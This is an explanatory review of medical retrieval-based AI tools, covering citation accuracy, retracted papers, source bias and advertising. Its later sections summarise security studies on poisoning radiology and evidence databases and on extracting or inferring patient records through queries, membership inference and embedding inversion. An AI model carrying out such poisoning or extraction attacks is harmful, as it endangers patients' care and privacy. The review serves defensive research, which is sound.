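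HallOumi was too strict. When the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that HallOumi had missed. After correcting for its errors, they estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Including uncited factual claims lowers the share of statements with a supporting citation to about 40%.

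In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but that instruction wasn't in any of the cited pages.

Agnoli and colleagues mention another study, of simpler, non-medical questions, in which only 11% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support. The true rate for medical questions is therefore uncertain, but even at the top of the confidence interval, almost a third of the cited statements lack support. Overviews also cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

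Overviews with a larger share of supported statements were not more accurate. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' criteria, and the grades had almost no correlation with that share (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may answer mostly from its training and then find pages that seem to fit, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no answers from Gemini without retrieval. Either way, a citation is little evidence that an overview is right, and readers can't easily verify a correct statement if the linked page doesn't contain it.

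Much better results are possible in a narrow field. *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) tested MIRROR, a system that searches a curated collection on endocrinology, with 120 questions in the style of a specialist exam. A clinician who had not worked on the system checked the citations for 60 of its answers. In all 60, the source existed, MIRROR had represented the passage accurately, and the evidence supported the answer. With a sample of 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Exam questions also have settled answers, so supporting evidence is easier to find for them than for a worried parent's question.

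### Source quality

Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews' sources with the first five ordinary search results for the same question. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. They relied more on commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic health systems and government services.

The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six quality criteria, but the differences were small. Most of the criteria concern transparency, such as whether a page states its author, dates and funding, so an inaccurate page can still meet them. Overviews whose sources scored better on one of the two sets of criteria did slightly worse on accuracy and completeness.

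### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for reasons such as serious errors, fraud or plagiarism, so a medical tool that uses a retracted paper should at least mention the retraction. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools do this, using 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. Ten were the most cited retracted papers on record, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare about autism and the MMR vaccine. The other five were the most recent retractions as of 23 May 2025.

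For each paper, the researchers asked nine free AI tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. They marked each answer right or wrong, and counted vague wording such as "controversial" as wrong. An overview or list was right if it left the retracted paper out or gave a warning. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five tasks, and how many appeared without a warning in the first two.

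| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Included without warning (of 15 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three tools are the ones designed for research. Consensus was also the least consistent. When the researchers repeated its 75 questions, 19 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

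Labenbacher and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only healthcare and gave results for only some of the papers. In the abstract of their preprint, they reported that the tool got all five answers right for 2 of 13 papers. The published article leaves out that figure but describes OpenEvidence as strong on topic overviews and weak at identifying retracted papers.

Those two findings are compatible, since a tool can keep a retracted paper out of its overviews and still fail to identify the retraction when someone asks about the paper. The overviews probably matter more to a doctor with a clinical question, who is unlikely to name a particular paper. But leaving a retracted paper out of an overview doesn't prove that the tool screens for retractions. The tool may never have had the paper, or it may have ranked a newer one higher.

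The test took place between June and September 2025, used free versions and covered only 15 papers, so it doesn't show how today's products compare. Other studies have found the same weakness with larger samples, though mostly in general chatbots. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes two of them. In the first, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted ones by the anaesthesia researcher Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid ones. In the second, Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems.

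A tool that is better at finding papers can also rely on retracted ones more often. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low number may not be the result of screening out retracted papers.

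### How a retraction gets lost

A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice added. A retrieval database reflects the retraction only if somebody links the notice to the paper and updates the stored copy. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on fixed databases that their owners don't regularly synchronize with PubMed or with Crossmark, a service that tracks changes to published papers. They could not confirm this without internal access to the tools.

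The retraction label can also get lost during indexing. If the word "retracted" appears only in the title, a passage from the results section may reach the model without it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay calls uploaded files a blind spot. A PDF that a doctor saved before the retraction contains no notice, so the tool will miss the retraction unless it looks the paper up elsewhere.

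Information about retractions is easy to find, because Crossref, an organization that registers scholarly publications, distributes the Retraction Watch database. Yet MSK Library, a cancer centre's library, reported in *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* that none of the AI search tools appeared to check the database. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) drew a random sample of retracted papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. OpenAlex marked 392 of these as retracted. Even so, 53% were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

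Gracia also measured how many retracted papers remain in peS2o, a public collection of research papers for training language models. Of the 18,553 retracted health and biology papers he searched for, about 8,831 (48%) were in the collection. In a sample of 145 retracted papers from all fields, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. Gracia matched papers by title and year and used an AI model to do the checking, so the counts are approximate.

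The collection is a training corpus, so these figures show that retracted papers, like outdated guidelines, can remain in training text, but not how many a clinical tool would retrieve. Not all of these papers' claims are false. Retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a paper published twice may still have sound results.

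Clear labels would probably help. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had a date and a label, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Gracia didn't repeat the test with retracted papers, but the result fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that large models handle outdated guidance well when the prompt includes an end date.

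### The BMJ Open audit and newer results

For an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek 10 questions in each of five subjects in February 2025. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that they rated highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

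The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. This is a reasonable stress test, but they acknowledged that it may overstate how often ordinary users get bad answers. The models are also nearly two years old, and the researchers noted that chatbots do not look up current information by default. The result therefore describes chatbots in early 2025 and provides little evidence about tools that search a curated medical database.

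Agnoli and colleagues used realistic questions in September 2026, and 93.4% of the overviews passed a general check for factual errors. But that check missed many problems. For 2,065 questions, physicians had listed specific wrong or potentially harmful claims to watch for, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one. For emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews directed the user to care with suitable urgency.

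These rates can't be compared directly with the 49.6%, because the questions and scoring were different. The newer results suggest that omissions are now a bigger problem than errors. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. The overviews also earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness, although the criteria were designed for somewhat longer answers.

### Accurate citations that still mislead

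*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, argues that an answer can mislead a patient through what it omits, even if every sentence is true and every citation is correct. A doctor thinks about why the patient is asking a question, while a retrieval system tends to answer it literally. The system may also take a fact from a source without the context needed to understand it.

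The researchers put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Some concerned 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as disputed. Every answer from both systems mentioned the dispute when the query was just the name of the condition, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the query asked for its symptoms. A patient who already believes in the diagnosis is more likely to ask about symptoms, and so less likely to be told that it is disputed.

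The researchers also asked why each of 28 medical procedures was "safe" and why it was "dangerous". To measure how much the sources overlapped, they divided the number of pages cited in both answers by the total number of different pages cited. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Two answers that each cite seven pages and share two would score roughly 0.16. Patients who began with opposite assumptions would therefore mostly receive different evidence. Sometimes both answers cited the same balanced page but used different parts of it.

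Answers about complications had a similar problem. Only 4% of Google's and 5% of Perplexity's included any figures on how often complications occur, and few mentioned the procedure's benefits. In another case, Google's overview noted that many patients choose a double mastectomy to avoid the cancer's return. But according to the cited page, the operation prevents no more cancer than less extensive surgery does, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations.

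This is good evidence that wording changes what patients see, but weaker evidence of harm, because Wong and colleagues analysed the answers and did not measure what patients understood or did after reading them. The researchers also built the queries from templates designed to expose the problem, and GPT-4o did much of the labelling. Both products have changed since, though the omissions Agnoli and colleagues found in 2026 suggest that Google's product still has part of the problem.

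### What doctors choose

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and Harvard, tested AI systems' medical advice on 100 cases built from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. An AI system could lose points for recommending a harmful action or for leaving out an important one. The researchers later added tests from 2026.

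Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and omissions caused more than 80% of these errors. The four clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates. So retrieval tools can give more complete advice than general models, which is evidence against the strongest version of Wong and colleagues' argument. But retrieval may not fully explain the difference. Wu and colleagues think the clinical tools' developers had already written careful instructions for giving medical advice.

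In a randomized experiment in the same study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they used conventional resources without AI, for two they could use GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Their plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. When free to choose, the physicians used various reference works and AI products, only some of which were associated with better plans.

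OpenEvidence (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion in a press release. It said that physicians had used its product in 22.3% of responses when free to choose, compared with 19.8% for all other outside chatbots combined, and called this a measure of trust. That part of the study had 202 responses, so the percentages correspond to 45 and 40 responses. A difference of five could easily be chance, and doctors may choose a tool because it is free or familiar. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations.

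In a blinded comparison, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*) had 149 physicians judge pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which could look up sources. On source quality, the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won was 38.8 percentage points higher than the share it lost. However, the researchers hid the citations in this main analysis, so the physicians were judging how well sourced the text seemed. With citations visible, the margin rose to 59.3 points, although the citation style may have revealed which tool wrote each answer.

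The physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many sources. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied most of the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

In contrast, researchers at NYU Langone reported in *Nature Medicine* that general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI product, including on 100 real clinical questions with 12 physicians judging the answers (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the results and the disclosures. Doctors use source-based tools a great deal, but the evidence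 on whether they prefer those tools' answers is mixed.

None of this settles the argument about patients. Unlike doctors, they may not know that most of the complications on a list are rare.

### Advertising and publisher partnerships

Money could affect medical answers through the sources a tool cites or through the advertisements beside the answer. There is some direct evidence of the first. Wong and colleagues found that answers about whether a medication works cited funded advertisements without identifying them as such, but they gave this as an example and did not measure how often it happens. The overviews' reliance on commercial health publishers is better documented, but Agnoli and colleagues found no evidence that payments caused it.

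OpenEvidence depends on advertising, and drug companies value its audience of prescribing doctors. OpenEvidence (2024) says in its advertising policy that advertisements are clearly marked and run on a system with no connection to the one that produces answers, and that advertisers cannot influence the content. None of the audits described here tested or contradicted these claims. Researchers could test them by checking whether answers favour a drug more often while its manufacturer is advertising on OpenEvidence.

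Even if the policy works perfectly, it protects only the text of the answer. An advertisement for a new heart drug beside an accurate answer about beta-blockers could still affect what the doctor prescribes. Measuring this effect would require prescribing data as well as a review of the answers.

Publisher partnerships raise a separate concern about bias. OpenEvidence (2025) announced an agreement that gives it everything the *New England Journal of Medicine* and its sister titles have published since 1990, and it has a similar agreement with the *JAMA* group. Its reference lists also highlight papers from "top journals", according to OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?*. AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* reported an expert's concern that basing answers purely on these two groups could introduce bias, although the tool also draws on PubMed and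 other publishers.

Bias could also arise without anyone intending it. If a tool has the full text of one journal but only the abstracts of another, it has many more passages from the first to match with a question, and could cite that journal more often as a result. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, ask whether such agreements affect which research reaches doctors, and whether a ranking that favours guidelines and large trials undervalues studies of routine care. They have an interest in the answer because they write for Open Pharma, which promotes the communication of research sponsored by drug companies.

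Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and came from high-impact sources, and that their concentration in particular journals varied by specialty. OpenEvidence's partnerships with publishers could explain this pattern, but so could a selection method that favors influential research. Comparing the references it gives for the same questions before and after a publisher signs an agreement would help to separate the two explanations.

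## Security experiments on falsified documents and patient data

The failures described so far can occur without an attacker. Security researchers study what happens when somebody deliberately adds false documents to a retrieval database, or questions a system to learn about the patients whose records it holds. They usually build their own system, attack it, and count how often the attack works. The results depend heavily on what they let the attacker see and change.

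### Altered radiology reports

Some radiology systems search for earlier images that resemble a new one, then give the model those images and their reports. In May 2026, Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when someone tampers with such a collection (*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). An altered report could lead a doctor to miss an urgent finding or order an unnecessary procedure.

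The attacker in this study can add entries to the database and has a sample of similar data, but cannot see users' questions or what the search returns. The researchers added 40 altered pairs of images and reports, less than 1% of the database. The changes to the images were hard to see but made the search more likely to return those images. The reports were wrong but clinically plausible, because models often disregard obvious errors.

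The experiments then tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue images. The attack lowered performance by 8.78% on average, but the effect varied a lot. The table shows GPT-5's scores on true-or-false questions about the X-rays, on a scale where 0% is equal to guessing and 100% is perfect. The ranges cover two search models.

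| Condition | MIMIC-CXR | IU-XRay |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 61.3% | 88.3% |
| Clean database | 73.2% | 93.9% |
| Poisoned database, all questions | 63.5–66.7% | 92.0–93.5% |
| Poisoned database, only when the search returned an altered entry | 50.0% | 87.4% |

On MIMIC-CXR, poisoning the database removed more than half of the benefit of retrieval. When the search returned an altered entry, GPT-5 performed worse than it had without retrieval. The false text seems to have caused most of the damage, because performance clearly recovered when the researchers kept the altered images but restored the original reports.

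In the main test, the system passed only the best match to the model, so when that match was an altered entry, the model had no other case to compare it with. Retrieving several cases would allow a comparison, but would also give altered entries more chances to appear. Once 8% of the entries were altered, at least one turned up in the search results for nearly every question.

Yang and colleagues tested three filters that clean the database before any search. One removes unusual or suspiciously repetitive images, another does the same for text, and the third discards mismatched pairs of images and reports. All three left the attack's success rate largely unchanged, probably because the altered entries closely resemble real ones.

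None of these filters checks where an entry came from. A hospital could stop this attacker earlier by accepting reports only from its own radiology system, and only after a radiologist has signed them. The study starts with the false entries already in the database, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to get past such a check. It also covers only flat images, not CT or MRI scans.

### False medical evidence

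*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, October 2026) presents a benchmark that gives the attacker even more power. The false passage always reaches the model, so the benchmark measures the harm a passage does after the search has returned it. In the beta-blocker case, this would be like giving the model an invented guideline excerpt that recommends the drug for life.

An AI model wrote one false passage for each exam question to support a particular wrong answer. Some passages imitated outdated guidelines, while others reversed a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment). Three AI judges kept only passages that were subtly wrong. In a blinded check, human reviewers found that 93.9% of the accepted material was plausible and supported the wrong answer.

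When models used the false passages uncritically, their accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that real but outdated documents overturned most of GPT-5.5's correct answers, so a model that uncritically uses the documents it receives is vulnerable to accidental errors as well as deliberate falsification.

Med-TrustRouter, the defence in this study, has the system produce five candidate answers, including one that ignores the passage and one that relies on it. A second model judges whether the passage is reliable. A small trained program then keeps the model's original answer unless another candidate looks clearly better. The table compares Med-TrustRouter with other methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column shows results on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with genuine evidence.

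| Method | False evidence | False evidence, harder questions | Genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.4% | 72.9% | 48.1% |
| Plain retrieval | 54.7% | 34.1% | 69.7% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 68.2% | 70.5% |

Ignoring every passage protects well against poisoning, but it loses more than 20 points when the evidence is genuine. A useful defence must therefore tell good evidence from bad. Med-TrustRouter did this fairly well, but InstructRAG, an existing method, did slightly better in all three columns.

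Med-TrustRouter's advantage came from another part of the benchmark, which gives the model a corrupted chain of reasoning instead of a document. On the harder questions there, Med-TrustRouter scored 71.1% and InstructRAG 54.6%. This advantage matters for systems that pass reasoning from one model to another, but less for a tool that only retrieves documents. Med-TrustRouter also needs about 5.8 model calls per question and training on questions with known answers.

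The judge that rates the passages caught about 92% of the false ones, but it might do worse on kinds of falsification the benchmark doesn't include. All the main tests used multiple-choice questions and artificial passages. Zhang and colleagues leave naturally occurring medical misinformation to future work.

### Data extraction from medical conversations

In a data extraction attack, the attacker tries to obtain the contents of the database rather than change the answers, as a poisoner does. In *The Good and the Bad* (2024), an early study of the problem, Zeng and colleagues put medical conversations and company emails into retrieval databases and connected them to Llama models and GPT-3.5. Some queries made the models repeat the retrieved private text, sometimes word for word. Those models are now obsolete, but the study started a line of research into new attacks and defences.

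*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences under the same conditions. One of the four main datasets was HealthCareMagic, about 112,000 real conversations between patients and doctors on a consultation website. The others contained emails, *Harry Potter* text and information about Pokémon. The attacker could submit many queries and read the answers but could not open the database. A successful attack on HealthCareMagic would expose patients' symptoms, medicines and medical histories.

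An attack has to do two things. It must get the search to return many different records, and it must get the model to reveal them. The researchers measured the search part like this:

coverage = number of different records retrieved / total number of passages retrieved

Coverage is the share of retrieved passages that are different records. If 200 queries return three passages each, and 300 of those 600 passages are different records, coverage is 50%. Averaged over the four datasets, coverage ranged from 11.7% for random-text queries to 60.9% for an attack that adapts its queries to reach unexplored parts of the database. The adaptive attack did much worse when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's, so an outsider who doesn't know which model a hospital uses would have more trouble.

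Qi and colleagues also tested three of the attacks on Chinese doctor-patient conversations and Vietnamese medical questions and answers. In the table, "copying" means the word overlap between the answer and the retrieved text. The last column gives the results when the system instructed the model to summarize the passages instead of repeating them.

| Dataset and attack | Coverage | Copying, no defence | Copying, with summary instruction |
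|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, random words | 15.0% | 60.7% | 36.1% |
| Chinese, adaptive | 51.0% | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Chinese, ordinary-looking questions | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Vietnamese, random words | 7.5% | 100.0% | 4.2% |
| Vietnamese, adaptive | 39.5% | 99.0% | 12.9% |
| Vietnamese, ordinary-looking questions | 24.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The summary instruction greatly reduced copying and added only a few words to the prompt. But measuring word overlap can miss privacy breaches. The ordinary-looking questions produced almost no copying because the model answered in its own words, and a paraphrase can still reveal that a patient has HIV.

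The attack that uses ordinary-looking questions was also the hardest to block. An AI classifier that rejects suspicious queries stopped most of the other attacks, which openly ask for the retrieved text, but did little against this one. An instruction not to reveal private information was less effective against it too.

The system's design also affected the leaks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more text than two small open models, apparently because they follow instructions better, including an attacker's. Splitting the database into fixed-length passages reduced extraction. When the data was stored as short facts, such as a patient's name linked to a drug, each retrieved word contained more private information. That format is convenient for a medical database, so developers may have to give up some convenience to protect privacy.

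### Membership inference in a clinic's database

An attacker may be able to infer a patient's condition without seeing any text from their record. For example, knowing that a patient has a file in an HIV clinic's database suggests that they have HIV. Knowing that they have a file in a general hospital's database would reveal much less, because a large share of the local population may have files there.

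In the experiments, the attacker already holds all or much of a document and uses membership inference to link it to a particular database. This could matter if, for example, someone has a copy of a consultation that doesn't name the clinic, or buys stolen files and wants to know where they came from. Someone who knows only a patient's name couldn't use it to obtain a diagnosis.

*BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the limit on an answer's length to infer whether a record is in the database. The attacker holds a copy of the record and compares it with answers produced under different limits. As the limit rises, the answers move closer to the original text, and they do so faster when the record is in the database. The researchers put 8,000 HealthCareMagic records into a database, then tested the attack on 1,000 of them and on 1,000 records that were not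 in the database.

Studies of membership inference often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen record from the database higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In one set-up, with the small open model Mistral-7B and the embedding model BGE, BudgetLeak had an AUC of 0.868. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of outside records as being in the database, it correctly flagged 13.4% of the records that were.

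Leakage was much higher with Llama-3-8B and a different embedding model. The AUC was 0.997, and the attack found 42.9% of the records at the same false-positive rate. These results apply to an attacker who knows the system's components and has similar data to practise on. A version of the attack that did not use that knowledge found 18.5% of the records with Llama and 4.8% with Mistral.

### How many matches would be right

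The test used equal numbers of records from inside and outside the database. An attacker with a long list of candidates would probably face very different proportions. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 candidate documents, and 100 of them are in the database. At the rates for Mistral with BGE:

true matches = 13.4% × 100 = 13.4

false matches = 0.1% × 9,900 = 9.9

The attack would produce about 23 matches, 13 right and 10 wrong. A false-positive rate of only 0.1% would produce that many wrong matches because it applies to a very large group. The table shows how the proportions change the result.

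| In the database, out of 10,000 | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 670 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 13 | 10 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12% |

This makes the attack a poor way to find a clinic's few patients in a long list of people. It is more dangerous for someone who is already under suspicion. If an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee's file is in the database, a match raises that to about 99%. Without a match, it falls only to about 46%, because the attack misses most of the files in the database.

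The 0.1% false-positive rate comes from a single false match among 1,000 outside records, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, the example with 100 records would produce more than 50 false matches alongside the same 13 true ones.

### Attacks with fewer queries

BudgetLeak uses 14 queries per document and requires the attacker to control the length limit, which many tools don't let users change. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needed only five detailed questions and no special settings. The attacker asks about facts in the document, then uses a separate model to check whether the document supports statements in the answers. If the system answers correctly, it probably retrieved the document.

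On a public collection of biomedical abstracts, this attack had an AUC of 0.989 with Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft. It found 78.4% of the documents at a 1% false-positive rate. This is a much larger share than BudgetLeak found, but at ten times the false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 candidate documents were in the database, the attack would produce about 78 true matches and 99 false ones.

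The results varied by model and collection. On COVID-19 abstracts, the attack's AUC was 0.893 with Phi-4 and 0.757 with Google's small Gemma 2. When Nguyen and colleagues turned off retrieval but kept the questions, the attack did about as well as guessing, so the signal came from the database rather than from hints in the questions.

*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) turns each document into a short exam and counts the system's correct answers. On two biomedical collections, the attack found between 81.7% and 99.6% of the documents at a 0.5% false-positive rate, depending on the model. It was more accurate than the five-query attack on the same collections, but it used 28 questions per document by default, and its performance levelled off only after 20 to 24.

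Both studies used published abstracts, so nobody's privacy was at risk. Abstracts may also be easier to attack than patient records because each one reports its own numbers and findings, while thousands of clinic notes may describe the same routine check for a common condition. The studies don't show how much this similarity would hinder the attacks.

Li and colleagues point out that data owners could also use membership inference to detect unauthorized use of their material. A publisher, for example, could test whether a medical tool had copied its articles.

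### Recovering text from embeddings

The attacks on records described so far work through questions and answers. Another kind starts with a copy of the embeddings, perhaps from a stolen backup or a badly secured database. A model trained on many pairs of texts and embeddings can learn to reconstruct the words from the numbers in an embedding, even though those numbers may look anonymous.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed texts from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Their method exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (about two dozen words) long. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. A passage of several hundred words is harder to reconstruct because a list of the same length has to represent much more text.

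That attack needs access to the model that made the embeddings. Jha and colleagues relaxed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by translating embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one, without any text that both models had embedded. From the translated embeddings, they could infer information about diseases in patient records, though much less than the full text.

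Deleting patient notes and keeping only their embeddings doesn't make a database anonymous. Whatever their status under privacy law, embeddings of patient records need the same security as the records.

### Defences and their costs

A defence against one attack may do nothing against another. Bodea and colleagues found that few papers state exactly which kind of leak they are trying to prevent. The experiments also measure protection much better than they measure the loss of answer quality. The table gives the clearest results, but its rows aren't directly comparable because the attacks, datasets and measures differ.

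| Defence | Tested against | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring sensitive details | Data extraction, non-medical text | Moderate reduction in leaked content | Less specific passages |
| Synthetic replacement | Data extraction, non-medical text | Similarity to the source fell to 53.1%, the lowest of the defences compared | Long preparation; may lose details |
| Differential-privacy noise | Five-query attack, biomedical abstracts | AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.913 | Less reliable answers as noise increases |
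| Query rewriting | BudgetLeak, HealthCareMagic | AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.984 | An extra model call; may change the question |
| Minimum similarity score | Adaptive data extraction, four datasets | Coverage fell from 60.9% to 24.0% | Search misses more relevant passages |
| Detector for membership attacks | Five-query attack, biomedical abstracts | Flagged 73.8% of attack queries | Also flagged 59.6% of ordinary queries |

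Removing names, dates, addresses and other identifying details is an obvious first step for patient records. However, none of these experiments compared the same medical database before and after de-identification. The closest test is of VAGUE-GATE, which rewrites sensitive details in the retrieved passages before the model receives them. Qi and colleagues found that it gave only moderate protection because most of the surrounding text stayed the same.

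Removing names would probably protect less against membership inference, because the attacks match facts in a document the attacker already has, and many of those facts would remain. De-identification also creates a practical problem at the bedside. A doctor who asks about a particular patient needs the system to find that patient's record, so some details must remain until after the search. Bodea and colleagues make a similar point about where in the process to apply protection.

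A method called SAGE rewrites the entire collection as synthetic text and searches only the new version, so no query can retrieve an original record. It did better than the other defences in the same test, but that test used only *Harry Potter* and Pokémon text. Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting HealthCareMagic would take more than ten days and cost about $217. They consider this expensive, but $217 is a small sum for a hospital, and running the work in parallel would probably save time.

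The effect on medical usefulness is harder to judge. Synthetic consultations might still help a model answer general questions about a rash, but a synthetic version of one patient's chart is useless if the rewriting changes a dose or an allergy. The method therefore suits databases of example cases better than live patient records.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what an answer can reveal about any one record. Take two databases that are identical except that one contains a certain patient's record. For any set of possible answers, a system with this protection must satisfy:

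probability with the record ≤ *e*^ε × probability without the record

The same must hold with the two databases swapped. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and *e* is about 2.72. Adding the record can make an answer at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and up to 2.72 times as likely if ε is 1. The system adds randomness to meet the guarantee, so a stronger guarantee usually means less accurate answers.

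The definition also limits the AUC of any membership attack to at most *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε), which is about 0.73 when ε is 1. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise modelled on a differentially private system, the five-query attack still reached an AUC of 0.913, so the noise can't have guaranteed an ε below about 2.35 for the five queries together. It did reduce the AUC of a weaker attack, which relies on yes-or-no questions, from 0.756 to near chance, at 0.518.

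Repeated questions make the differential privacy guarantee harder to maintain because, in the simplest analysis, the ε values of separate answers add up. This is a serious problem for a hospital tool that answers questions all day. A doctor who retrieves a patient's chart also wants the answer to depend strongly on that one record, which differential privacy prevents. The method makes more sense for questions about groups, such as how often a drug caused a rash.

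In query rewriting, a model rephrases each question before the search. This can disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording, but the newer attacks depend on the content of the answers. Guan and colleagues' exam attack kept an accuracy of 98.8% even when the system rewrote both the questions and the answers. In BudgetLeak's test with Mistral, rewriting the answers worked better than rewriting the questions, but it lowered the AUC only from 0.892 to 0.845.

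### Access limits

Detectors are meant to block suspicious queries, but those in the five-query attack are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. GPT-4, acting as a detector, flagged 6.1% of the attack's queries on biomedical abstracts and 3.3% of ordinary ones. Mirabel, a detector that looks for queries unusually close to a single document, caught far more attacks but also flagged most ordinary queries. Doctors often ask about one specific document too, and few would keep using a tool that treated more than half of their questions as attacks.

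Another way to limit access is to set a minimum similarity score, so that the search returns only passages that match the query closely enough. On HealthCareMagic, the adaptive attack's queries mostly scored around 0.2, while the ordinary-looking questions scored around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore blocked much of the adaptive attack but not the ordinary-looking questions. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly everything, but legitimate users also lost many relevant passages.

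Query limits would hinder mass attacks. Testing 10,000 documents with five queries each takes 50,000 queries, or 250 days for a user limited to 200 a day. BudgetLeak would need 140,000 queries for the same task. But a daily limit wouldn't protect a particular patient, since five queries are well within normal use.

Reducing the number of queries per document can also weaken an attack. When BudgetLeak used three queries instead of 14 on a set of general web questions, its AUC barely changed (from 0.980 to 0.974), but the share of records it found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 1.3%. A developer could block this attack more simply by not letting users control the length limit.

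The most direct protection is to restrict which records a person can search. If a doctor's query covers only the open chart, it cannot reveal other patients' records, but the doctor can no longer search for similar patients. None of these experiments tested this restriction, because the attacker always had a system that searches the whole database.

### Differences from a real hospital

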